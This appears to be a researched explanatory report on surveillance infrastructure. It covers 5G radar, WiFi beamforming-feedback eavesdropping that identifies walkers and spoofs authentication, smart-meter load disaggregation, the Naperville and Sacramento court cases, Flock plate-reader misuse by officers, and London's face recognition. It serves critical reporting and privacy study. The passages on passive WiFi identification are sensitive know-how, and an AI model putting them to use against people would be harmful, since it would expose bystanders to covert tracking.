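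China already has much of the underlying network. *Nation spearheads 5G-A network across 300 cities* (Ma, 2025) reports that operators had installed 5G-Advanced in more than 300 cities by June 2025. China Mobile said then that the base stations could work as a distributed radar, but it was still testing this in Shenzhen. The AI-generated digest on Caixin's page says each base station for low-altitude coverage costs more than $143,550 and that operators would need many of them. Radar is mainly useful for tracking drones that break the rules, since those that obey can be tracked more cheaply. Chinese standards in force since May 2026 require civilian drones to transmit their location throughout each flight, Sixth Tone (2025) reports.

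The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) proposes two layers of detection. The first uses AI to find drones connected to the mobile network by flagging unusual SIM cards and devices that move fast along unusual paths. The second uses 5G antennas as radar to find unconnected drones and balloons, at first around critical infrastructure. The Commission also wants to change spectrum rules so that operators may use their frequencies for sensing, and it names the military and police among the users. The first layer needs no new radio technology, and a similar analysis could flag unusual movements of the phones people carry.

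Cell masts have tracked drones in city trials and government programs, but their use for tracking pedestrians is still limited to studies and simulations. Pedestrians are harder to track mostly because buildings hide them and traffic surrounds them with other moving objects, while drones fly in nearly empty sky. Weak echoes are not the main reason, since a person usually reflects more than a small drone, which has an average radar cross-section of about 0.05 square meters in the NIST simulation.

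A network built to detect drones would make it cheaper to track people later, because the operator would already have the receivers, the computing equipment and the right to use the spectrum. It would still need to add beams and software suited to street level. If the authorities had approved the network only for air safety, using it to track people would be function creep.

### How WiFi devices reveal the people around them

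WiFi sensing works over shorter distances, often inside homes and workplaces. Researchers long relied on channel state information, a detailed measurement of how the signal at each frequency changes between transmitter and receiver. WiFi chips calculate it to correct errors but rarely make it available to other software, so an attacker needs particular hardware with modified firmware to read it.

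Beamforming feedback, which routers use to aim their signal, is much easier to get. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, describe how a router obtains it:

1. The router announces a measurement and sends a connected laptop a test packet that contains no data.
2. The laptop compares the signal it receives with the known original. For each frequency it obtains a table of numbers, H, with one entry for every pair of router and laptop antennas.
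3. The laptop splits the table into three parts, H = USV†. The matrix V contains the directions in which the router should transmit, and the laptop compresses the part it needs into a short list of angles.
4. The laptop sends the angles back without encryption.

A laptop on a WiFi network sends the router reports that describe the radio channel between them as a set of angles. A person who walks between the two devices changes the channel and therefore the angles. Anyone within range can record these reports with an ordinary WiFi device, without the network's password. One eavesdropper can collect the reports from every connected device, each describing a different path through the room. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a primer on sensing with ordinary WiFi equipment, cites studies that used the reports to count people in a crowd and to work out passwords typed on payment terminals.

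### The BFId experiment

In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) were the first to test whether these reports could identify people. In November 2024, they recorded 197 volunteers walking past WiFi equipment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Each walked normally back and forth 20 times, giving 40 recordings per person. The volunteers also walked quickly, wore a backpack, carried a crate of bottles and passed through a turnstile.

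The equipment collected about ten feedback reports a second from each of four positions, so a typical walk produced 40 reports. Each report contained 740 angles. The researchers trained a fairly simple neural network on 80 percent of the normal walks and tested whether it could identify the walker in the rest. Technical problems had left usable feedback for only 161 of the 197 people. Among these, the network identified the right person 99.5 percent of the time, while guessing would have been right less than 1 percent of the time.

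The same type of network reached only 82.4 percent with channel state information, for 170 people. The researchers had expected channel state information to do better than the feedback, which is a compressed version of it with fewer measurements per second. They suggest that compression may remove noise. Part of the gap came from their simple model, since a more specialized method from earlier research did better on the same channel data.

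The researchers also checked whether the network had learned to recognize the recording session instead of the person. They had recorded the empty room before each volunteer entered. When the network was given these recordings, its top two guesses included the volunteer recorded just before or after in only 2.3 percent of cases, which suggests that it was responding to people's bodies. Feedback also remained reliable when people changed their walking style, and discarding many of the reports barely reduced accuracy.

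The attacker still needs labeled examples of each person's walk. Todt and colleagues suggest labeling each walk with the network address of the phone the person is carrying. The system could later recognize the same walk, without knowing the person's name, when they have deliberately left the phone behind, for instance on the way to a protest.

### What BFId does not show about open streets

The neural network matched every person to someone in its training data and had no option to label a person as a stranger. On a street, most passers-by would be strangers. If an improved system could reject strangers but still wrongly matched 1 percent of them to someone on its list, it would produce 100 false matches for every 10,000 strangers who passed. The experiment did not estimate the real error rate.

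The setting was also unusually orderly. The volunteers, whose average age was 23, followed a fixed path, and the researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. Each took part for no more than an hour, so the study did not test whether the system would recognize somebody months later in winter boots. Todt and colleagues list long-term reliability and the effect of nearby moving objects among the open questions.

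The most serious obstacle may be the position of the devices. When the researchers trained the system on the path to one antenna and tested it on another, accuracy mostly fell below 5 percent. KIT's press release *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025) describes the accuracy as independent of the perspective, but this is true only if the system trains and tests on the same perspective. In a café, customers' laptops move all day, and each new position creates a new path. An attacker would do better with devices that stay in place, such as a printer or a wall-mounted television.

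BFId is therefore good evidence that a fixed WiFi installation could recognize a limited group of regular visitors, such as the staff of an office, but weak evidence that citywide tracking would work. Morsbach concedes in the press release that spies and criminals have easier methods today, such as breaking into security cameras or video doorbells. The KIT team is worried because WiFi is nearly everywhere and arouses no suspicion.

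Zhang and colleagues show that the compressed reports contain more information than they appear to. In principle, the angles alone are not enough to recover the full table H. But if a device has only one antenna, H is a single row of numbers. The angles then give the proportions between the numbers, and a signal-strength figure in the same message indicates their overall size. For devices with several antennas, the team statistically estimated the most likely table.

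They then used the reconstructed data to fool security systems that recognize a user or device by its WiFi channel. They succeeded at the first attempt in more than 93 percent of single-antenna cases, and within five attempts in 73 percent of multi-antenna cases. Their tests included apartments and outdoor locations. They did not try to identify passers-by, but their method might let an eavesdropper use some of the older channel state information techniques without special hardware.

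Sensing is also becoming part of the WiFi standard. The engineering association IEEE has developed an extension, 802.11bf, that lets devices request and schedule sensing measurements instead of relying on passing traffic. Todt and colleagues objected that the plans contained no privacy protections. Encrypting the feedback would keep out people without the network's password, but not whoever runs the router.

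### Optical fiber as a vibration sensor

The cables that connect masts and routers can also work as sensors. In distributed acoustic sensing, a device at one end of an optical fiber sends thousands of laser pulses a second through it, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. Footsteps, digging or a passing truck stretch the fiber very slightly and change the phase of the returning light. The delay in the light's return shows where along the cable the disturbance occurred, usually to within several meters over distances of tens of kilometers. Companies use the technique to protect pipelines and railways, and seismologists have used spare telecom fibers to record earthquakes. An operator can turn an existing cable into a long row of vibration sensors by adding equipment at one end. The sensor detects only what happens near the cable, and city traffic can easily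 mask a pedestrian's footsteps. It can detect that somebody walked past, but identifying that person would take another source, such as a camera or phone records.

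## Electricity meters and grid sensors

Electricity meters are already attached to most homes. US utilities have installed more than 100 million smart meters, which record how much electricity a household uses and when. Software can sometimes work out from these readings which appliances are running, but police in Sacramento found suspects with only a list of customers who used a lot of power.

### What a smart meter records

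A smart meter measures the voltage and current entering a home, multiplies them to get the power, and adds up the power over a fixed interval. At the end of each interval it stores the energy used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The interval is typically 5, 15 or 30 minutes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The meter sends its readings to the utility, usually by radio.

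The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California has about 750,000 smart meters. They record hourly readings and send them every four hours, according to SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), a court filing. Staff can request a single reading at any time but cannot watch a home's electricity use live. A meter that loses power sends a "last gasp" message, which helps the utility find the fault. Many American meters also have a short-range radio that can send the home's latest power use to a device inside the home every five to seven seconds.

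### Working out which appliances are on

Load disaggregation starts from a simple equation:

P(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + pₙ(t) + e(t)

P(t) is the home's total power at time t, each p is the power of one appliance, and e is noise, such as measurement error and devices missing from the list. The software receives only the total and has to work out the other terms. A single reading is not enough, because 20 appliances that can each be on or off have more than a million possible combinations, so the software also uses changes in the total over time and information about typical appliances.

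George Hart, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an early solution in the 1980s, based on sudden steps in the total. Suppose that Ines Kowal's meter reported her flat's power every second, and that she had a kettle, a fridge and a heater, plus 60 watts of devices that are always on. One morning might look like this:

| Time | Change in power | New total | Likely cause |
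|---|---|---|---|
| 06:33 | +100 W | 160 W | Fridge starts |
| 06:34 | +1,500 W | 1,660 W | Heater on |
| 06:36 | +2,000 W | 3,660 W | Kettle on |
| 06:39 | −2,000 W | 1,660 W | Kettle off |
| 06:44 | −1,500 W | 160 W | Heater off |
| 06:50 | −100 W | 60 W | Fridge stops |

The software finds the steps in power use, groups them by size, and pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size. It then compares each pair with known appliances. A 2,000-watt load that lasts three minutes uses 0.1 kWh and is probably a kettle.

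The method fails if two appliances switch on in the same second, because their steps merge into one. Hart also measured reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Measuring it helps distinguish the fridge's motor from a 100-watt bulb, but not a kettle from an iron of the same wattage. Washing machines move through several power levels, and some heat pumps change their power so gradually that they produce no clear step.

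Neural networks instead use the shape of a whole stretch of readings. A network trained to find kettles would take Kowal's total from 06:30 to 06:50 and estimate the kettle's power at each moment. Ideally, the estimate would be zero until 06:36, about 2,000 watts until 06:39, and zero again afterwards. Researchers train these networks on data from homes where individual appliances have their own meters. The software compares the network's estimates with the appliance's metered readings and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

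*Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026), for example, uses the Karhunen-Loève transform, which approximates a stretch of data as a weighted sum of a few typical curves. A temporal convolutional network, which detects patterns in a sequence by sliding filters along it, then estimates what each appliance is doing.

### Accuracy in unfamiliar homes

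The same study tested several models on homes left out of their training data. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model recognizes that an appliance is on and how often it recognizes that it is off, so guessing would score 50 percent.

No model was best for every appliance in UK-DALE, a British data set. The new method scored 95.7 percent for the fridge and 82.5 percent for the kettle, but only 68.6 percent for the dishwasher. NILMFormer, another recent model, did better than the new method on the kettle, at 96.9 percent, but worse on the microwave, at 79.1 percent. An older type of network did little better than guessing on the fridge, at 50.8 percent.

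Even the high scores can be misleading when an appliance is rarely on. Suppose a kettle runs for 15 minutes a day and a model is right 97 percent of the time, whether the kettle is on or off. The model would find nearly all of those 15 minutes but also report the kettle as on for about 43 minutes when it was off.

The tests also cover few homes. UK-DALE contains five houses and REDD, the American data set in the study, contains six, so a model that works in the house held out for testing may still fail across a city. According to *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency* (2026), accuracy can fall in new homes because brands of the same appliance use power differently, households have different habits, and other appliances in the home add their own patterns.

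Language models may make it easier to adapt appliance monitoring to new homes. *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025) used a prompt describing typical appliances instead of training a model on labeled readings. The language model could identify appliance states in an unfamiliar American house, and changing the prompt adapted it to British homes.

A bigger obstacle to using these methods on a utility's records is that the models usually need readings every few seconds, which most utilities do not have.

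### How the reading interval limits what a meter reveals

In the invented example of Kowal's morning, a meter with 15-minute intervals would record a single figure of 0.385 kWh for 06:30 to 06:45. It would record the same figure if she had run the heater for 14 minutes instead of 10 and not boiled the kettle. The reading suggests that somebody is up, although a heater on a timer could also explain it.

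| Time between readings | Readings per day | What they can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | Unusually high use, and sometimes daily routines |
| 15 minutes | 96 | When people get up, go out, come home and sleep |
| 1 second | 86,400 | Which appliances are on |
| 1/15,000 second | About 1.3 billion | Differences between appliances of the same wattage |

The last row describes waveform sampling, which records the shape of the alternating current. American mains current completes 60 cycles a second, so 15,000 samples a second give 250 points per cycle. A kettle draws current in a smooth wave, while many phone chargers and televisions draw it in short pulses. These shapes can help identify small devices that barely change total power use.

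Experts disagree about how far apart meter readings must be to protect privacy. SMUD argued in court that its hourly readings raised no privacy concerns. It said the opposing side's expert, Stephen Wicker, had always considered intervals longer than half an hour harmless, until he testified in this case that hourly data "could" be a problem. EFF maintains that detailed usage data can reveal when people sleep, shower or go away. Both may be right, since hourly readings reveal little about a single evening, but several months of them can reveal a routine.

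### Meters with AI chips

Many of the first smart meters are nearing retirement, writes Hernandez (2026), in *The electric meter is growing a brain*, a sponsored article, and their replacements can analyze data on the spot. The grid technology company Utilidata has developed one such system, Karman, with the chipmaker Nvidia. It takes readings of voltage and frequency many times a second and processes them inside the meter or in a device attached to it, according to St. John, in *Can AI chips make the grid smarter?*

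Utilities mainly want to know how solar panels, batteries and car chargers affect the grid. Canary Media's *How AI chips could make smart meters smarter* adds that waveform data could show where equipment is starting to fail. But some uses involve household behavior. Utilidata's chief executive, Josh Brumberger, told Canary Media that its system might learn to distinguish people switching things on at home from branches hitting a power line. A manager at Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, mentioned disaggregation, which separates a home's total electricity use into individual devices, and "what customer behavior and customer signatures we can track".

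Brumberger says that with local processing, not all information has to leave the site. This could protect privacy if the meter discards the raw readings, but a short message that someone is home may be more revealing than the readings behind it. The devices are also reprogrammable, so a utility could add disaggregation after installing them. It is less clear how much data they store and for how long.

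Public accounts describe plans for these devices more clearly than installations. Aclara will be the first meter maker to build Karman into its products, according to Latitude Media's *Aclara joins Nvidia and Utilidata in bringing AI to the smart meter*. Enlit World's *Aclara to implement Utilidata's AI in smart meters* reports a gain in processing power of up to 100 times. St. John reports that the first projects will not replace all of a utility's existing meters, at least not right away. Utilities plan to put the devices in parts of the grid where they want more detail. The Michigan utility Consumers Energy planned its deployment for 2026, according to Latitude Media's *How one Michigan utility is using GRIP funding for edge computing*.

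Utilities can also monitor the grid without sampling each home so finely. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Smart meter*, they have often found it cheaper to put phasor measurement units at strategic points. These sensors measure the size and timing of the electrical waves on a power line. A unit on a line serving hundreds of homes reveals very little about any one of them.

### The Naperville ruling

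Naperville, Illinois, owns its electric utility and received $11 million in federal money to modernize its grid. It replaced residents' meters with smart ones that record electricity use every 15 minutes, and it keeps the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless connection, but that meter collected the same data. The group Naperville Smart Meter Awareness sued, arguing that the readings revealed when people slept, ate and left home, and that collecting them was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

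In August 2018, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*. It relied on an earlier Supreme Court case, *Kyllo v. United States*, in which police had used a thermal camera to detect heat from marijuana lamps in a house. The Supreme Court had ruled that the government carries out a search if it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The appeals judges considered the meter data at least as revealing as the thermal images.

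The city replied that customers give up their privacy by voluntarily sharing their data with the utility. The judges rejected this, partly because people have no real choice about having electricity at home.

The city still won, because the judges found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid rather than to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

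The judges never tested how much the readings revealed, because at that stage of the case they had to accept the group's claims as true. The ruling may also weaken with time. The legal scholar Kerr (2018) noted in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that it applies only until such meters come into general public use. The meters are now common, although mostly utilities use them to collect data.

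### Police searches of Sacramento's meter data

Police in Sacramento had the easy access to electricity data that the Naperville judges warned about. For about a decade, the local utility, SMUD, gave them lists of customers in whole zip codes who used more than a certain amount of electricity. The police were looking for illegal cannabis growers, whose lamps use a lot of power. In a clear case of function creep, the lists came from a unit that also analyzed meter data to catch people stealing power.

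EFF reports that the threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh the previous month. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips in total. Analysts knew that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use.

In May 2020, two sheriff's deputies came to Alfonso Nguyen's gate in Sacramento County and accused him of growing marijuana, according to Nguyen (2025), in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*. They said the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had told them he used a lot of electricity. Nguyen has a spinal injury, charges an electric wheelchair at home, and has to heat or cool the house almost constantly because his body cannot regulate its temperature. He refused to let the deputies in without a warrant, and one deputy put a hand over his gun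 and called Nguyen a liar. SMUD at first denied sharing his data, then admitted it a few days later. Deputies had also forced their way in a few years earlier and found nothing, though Nguyen does not say that a SMUD tip led to that visit.

EFF and a law firm sued SMUD and the city in September 2022 on behalf of the community group Asian American Liberation Network and the lawyer Khurshid Khoja. Nguyen later joined them. EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* says that the city imposed nearly $100 million in cannabis fines in two years, more than 85 percent of it on owners of Asian descent. It also says that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of the lists. SMUD denied any bias. An analyst had described suspects as Asian in an email, but SMUD said the email was a reply to a tip that had already described them that way.

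SMUD argued that state law required it to give police the data on request and that customers had consented through its privacy policy. California law allows disclosure for an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD had printed those words on its request form. In November 2025 the court ruled that routine requests for whole zip codes, without evidence of a particular crime, did not count as an ongoing investigation.

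In its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled for Khoja and Nguyen against SMUD under the state's privacy statute. The court found that the community group lacked standing, and it rejected the claims against the city and the police chief. It also rejected the argument that SMUD had violated the California Constitution, so the protection rests on a statute that the legislature could change. The court did not decide whether the program was discriminatory.

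SMUD may no longer give police zip code lists under the investigation exception unless there is a real investigation. Police can still ask about individual suspects. The case took more than three years and produced nearly 100,000 pages of evidence, according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), a request for about $2.1 million.

### Benefits to the grid and costs to privacy

Smart meters help utilities find faults, send out fewer meter readers, and charge less when demand is low. MIT Sloan reports that electricity losses fell by an average of 4 percent after utilities installed them, and by 5 to 7 percent at utilities with the most room to improve. Utilities can get all these benefits without giving police lists of customers. Billing by time of day requires some detail about when a home uses electricity, but a utility can delete old readings or combine those of many homes.

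Avoiding a smart meter is harder than leaving a phone at home. Sacramento Municipal Utility District customers can have an analog meter for about $145 plus $14 a month, but only about 700 have one. Every reading is linked to an account holder's name and address, so a utility can search all its customers at once without first having to identify them.

A meter is much less useful than a camera or a phone for following a person, though. A camera can show a face, and a phone can reveal its owner's movements across a city. A meter covers one building, and its readings usually don't show which resident switched on the light. On the evening of the tenants' meeting, Kowal's readings stayed level until ten, but they would have looked much the same if she had gone to the cinema or fallen asleep early.

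## Camera and license plate reader networks

A network of license plate readers can track a car across a country. Britain developed the technology in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. American police now use it widely, and most of their readers come from one company, Flock Safety, founded in 2017. Face recognition can similarly track people on foot. Police in London use it at chosen places, while China has built cameras into nationwide programs.

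### From a photograph to an alert

*Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (Popa, 2026) describes a Flock camera as a small computer that runs a modified version of Android. It can run on solar power and send its data over the mobile network, so installers can put it almost anywhere. When a car passes, the camera takes a picture and a machine learning model reads the plate. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), says in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that each reading gets a confidence score and that the system does not alert officers to low-scoring readings.

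The software also records details such as a vehicle's make, body type, color, damage, roof racks and replacement wheels, according to *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026). An officer without a plate number can type "green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker" and see matches within seconds. Another Flock tool, FreeForm, finds people as well as vehicles by their appearance, according to *Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026). The plate readers in Providence could not do this during the search for the Brown University gunman. *New Flock AI tool allows cops to search for suspects* (Corvin, 2026) describes a newer tool that looks for suspects by patterns in how vehicles move.

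Police can also wait for a car to appear. They put its plate on a hot list, and the system compares every new reading with the list and notifies them of a match. Hot lists contain vehicles that police are looking for or have picked out for real-time surveillance, explains Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*

Flock says its system collects no personal information, because it holds plates and pictures of vehicles but no names or addresses. This is a weak protection, since police can look up the owner in the vehicle register, and an officer who wants to follow somebody he knows does not need to.

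### The size of the network

Flock told *The Washington Post* that it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month (*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system.

Outside counts of Flock's cameras roughly agree. Volunteers for the campaign group DeFlock had mapped 133,607 plate readers of all brands by August 2026, about 110,000 of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) found 123,638 Flock cameras in service and 15,807 acoustic sensors in a researcher's data set.

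Until August 2026 the system deleted readings after 30 days by default. Flock then cut the default to seven days, but existing customers keep their current settings unless they change them. At 20 billion scans a month, a 30-day limit leaves about 20 billion records searchable at any time. A seven-day limit would leave fewer than 5 billion if every customer adopted it.

Flock also sells drones, which can reach places that have no fixed cameras. The company calls them its fastest-growing product line and plans to run the drone business as a separate brand, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

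### How local purchases became a national system

A city or police department leases Flock cameras for about $3,000 each per year. It chooses whether to share its data with other agencies and whether to search theirs. A town with ten cameras pays about $30,000 a year, but if it joins the national network, its officers can search cameras that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to lease. Each new member makes the network more useful to the next town considering joining.

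A town council might vote on ten cameras for its own streets, but neither the council nor Congress votes on a system for tracking cars nationwide, and no federal law governs how police use one. Officers do not need a warrant to run a search, and a single search can cover most of the country. *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026) reports that on January 31, 2026, police in Norcross, Georgia, used a smartphone to run a search that reached 6,098 separate camera networks.

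Langley replies that customers own their data and decide who may see it. But cities have sometimes lost track of who has access. Pflugerville, Texas, shut down and covered its cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Officials in Millcreek, Utah, found a Flock camera on city property, could not determine who had installed it or had access to it, and took it down.

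Even a city that knows its data-sharing settings controls only which agencies it shares data with directly. It can refuse to share with federal agents but still share with a neighboring police department that runs searches for those agents.

### Officers who searched for private reasons

Marci Bakely, who lives in Jefferson, Georgia, could not understand how her former boyfriend always knew where she was. He was the police chief of a small town 15 miles away. She bought a hidden-camera detector and asked mechanics three times to check her car for trackers. Then he told her in a text that he had used Flock.

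Bakely later looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released as public records. The chief had searched for her and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Police arrested him in November 2025 for stalking and misuse of a plate reader, and he died before trial.

The *Post* found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 cases, the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, has a broader list of 197 incidents that also includes wrongful stops and other errors. In one entry, an officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches on a former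 girlfriend and her acquaintances. A grand jury indicted him on 100 felony counts.

Flock points out that offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Even if each of the 197 incidents had involved a different user, offenders would be about one in 700. But nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the institute learned that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

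The logs can be used to prove misuse afterwards, which was much harder when an officer followed someone in a car. But they do little to help the victim while the misuse is happening. Bakely had no access to the chief's searches at the time, and she would have complained to the police department he ran.

### Immigration, abortion and loitering

Other searches were official business, but for purposes that many communities had not expected when they bought the cameras. In Denver, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that local officers had run more than 1,400 searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Police around New York State have done the same, according to research by civil rights groups described in *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement* (Quinlan, 2026). Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new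 deportation tool* that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE in some way, which can include sharing Flock data.

Flock says that ICE has no direct access to its system. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, reports that in November 2026 a spokesperson called Flock the only major plate reader company without a Department of Homeland Security contract. Both statements can be true while ICE gets the information it wants from local police. Flock has had to correct its public statements before. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged limited pilot projects with two of the department's agencies and said that some of the company's statements had been inaccurate.

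A sheriff's deputy in Texas searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. The Institute for Justice says he did so at the request of her abusive partner. An officer in Wisconsin allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited a clinic to seek an abortion. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted searching for her car and labeling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

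In September 2026, Biddle published an analysis of search logs from Plano, a small town in Illinois. Police agencies had searched its cameras more than 1,200 times under the label "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". Most of the departments were in Illinois or neighboring states, but the one in Norcross is more than 600 miles away. Many of the searches were for particular vehicles, and others were for people on foot.

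According to Colwell in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, officers choose the label from a menu of offenses that is based on national crime statistics categories and that Flock made compulsory in December 2025. Officers can choose any item, so the logs do not prove that all the searches were about loitering. Some officers may have picked a vague category to hide another purpose or to save time. The logs do show that a label for one of the most minor offenses was enough to search thousands of camera networks.

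All of these uses may be function creep, since companies sold plate readers to towns mainly as a way to catch car thieves and find missing people.

### Flock's new safeguards

On August 13, 2026, about a week after the *Post*'s investigation, Langley announced several changes besides the shorter retention period. By the end of the year, every police search would need a case code, except in emergencies. All police customers would have to use Audit Assistance, a feature that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for the same car. Only about a third had adopted it voluntarily. The system would also lock out users whose behavior looked abnormal, and cities could limit outside searches to certain offenses, for example allowing searches for stolen cars but not for immigration enforcement.

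The ACLU (2026) answered that police had easily got around earlier restrictions. When Flock introduced a filter in June 2025 to block prohibited searches, officers found that it accepted "investigation" or "hehehe" as a reason. An officer can still choose a false offense from a menu. The ACLU also noted that nobody has independently tested the audit tool, so the recent arrests could represent 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent.

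A required case code should help somewhat more than a free-text reason if someone checks it against the department's case files. The lockout might have stopped the police chief in Georgia, who searched for the same car hundreds of times. Shorter retention probably would not have, because he wanted to know where Bakely was that day. It would do more to protect people the police become interested in later, such as those who attended a protest a month earlier.

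Audits also take work. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85. Some of the flagged searches turned out to be for homicide investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest orders.

### Security flaws

Anyone who steals an officer's password may gain the officer's access to the network. Flock did not require all users to complete a second login step, such as entering a code sent to a phone, until August 2026. It has hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products and started a program for researchers to report flaws.

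The cameras themselves have also exposed data. In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can zoom in on people and follow them, were streaming to the open internet without a password. Hackers have since extracted data from a Flock camera that had been taken down, according to TechRadar's *Hackers found Flock cameras can track more than just cars*.

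### Crimes solved and wrong cars stopped

Langley says Flock assists police in solving more than a million crimes a year. Seets describes the company's estimate for 2025 as more than a million investigations that the cameras helped with. That is a weaker claim, since a camera can help find a car in a case that police never solve. Neither figure measures how many of the crimes police would have solved without the cameras.

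The evidence is better for stolen cars and missing people, because a match on a hot list can locate them directly. Flock says it detected over 20,000 stolen cars and more than 1,000 missing people in July 2026. Individual cases can also be persuasive. In Providence, for example, street cameras helped police follow up a tip. Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract in 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), the city's mayor said in May 2026 that the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree more quickly.

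Flock puts its error rate at fewer than nine per million alerts, counting only errors that people noticed and reported. Even when a camera reads a plate correctly, a mistake in the list it is checked against can trigger a false alert. In Brookfield, Wisconsin, officers stopped an innocent person at gunpoint after an alert for a vehicle that should not have been in the system. Langley says an officer must confirm every alert before acting, but checking the plate against the photograph would not have revealed that mistake.

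### Canceled contracts and broken cameras

The *San Francisco Standard* counted at least 39 canceled Flock contracts in 2026 by mid-August, according to Salon (2026). Between July and mid-August, DeFlock recorded 23 instances of governments ending or rejecting contracts or switching cameras off. Opposition crosses party lines. The council of Lago Vista, Texas, where Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to end its contract. Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* reports that people have also targeted and destroyed dozens of cameras across the country.

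Wilkins (2026) writes in *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* that voters rejected the cameras in numerous local referendums in November. Flock Safety, which investors had valued at $8.3 billion in August, cut 270 jobs in October and announced 391 more layoffs on December 2. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate or ban plate readers.

The network is still largely intact. Thirty-nine contracts are fewer than 1 percent of the communities Flock covers. Some cities also switch suppliers. Denver dropped Flock in February and turned to its competitor Axon, but it added new rules on data retention and on sharing data with federal authorities.

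### Live face recognition in Britain

Live face recognition compares people with a watchlist while they are still in front of the camera. The police create the watchlist by loading photographs of the people they want to find. Software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two different people. It also makes a template of every face that passes the camera and scores its similarity to those on the watchlist. If a score exceeds a set threshold, officers receive an alert with both pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

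Suppose Ines Kowal passes such a camera on her way to the tenants' meeting. Her closest match on the watchlist scores 0.41, below the threshold of 0.64, so the system raises no alert and, under the rules London's police follow, deletes her template at once. With the same camera and threshold but her own photograph on the list, she might score 0.8, and officers would know within seconds where she was.

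In facial recognition, a higher match threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and a threshold of 0.6, the software recognized 89 percent of the people on the list who walked past and wrongly matched about one in 6,000 other passersby. At lower thresholds it wrongly matched Black people more often than other people.

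According to the Met's annual report for the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false, and police made 962 arrests. Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people, which is too few cases to measure any bias precisely but enough to justify looking for one. The figures also cannot measure how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert.

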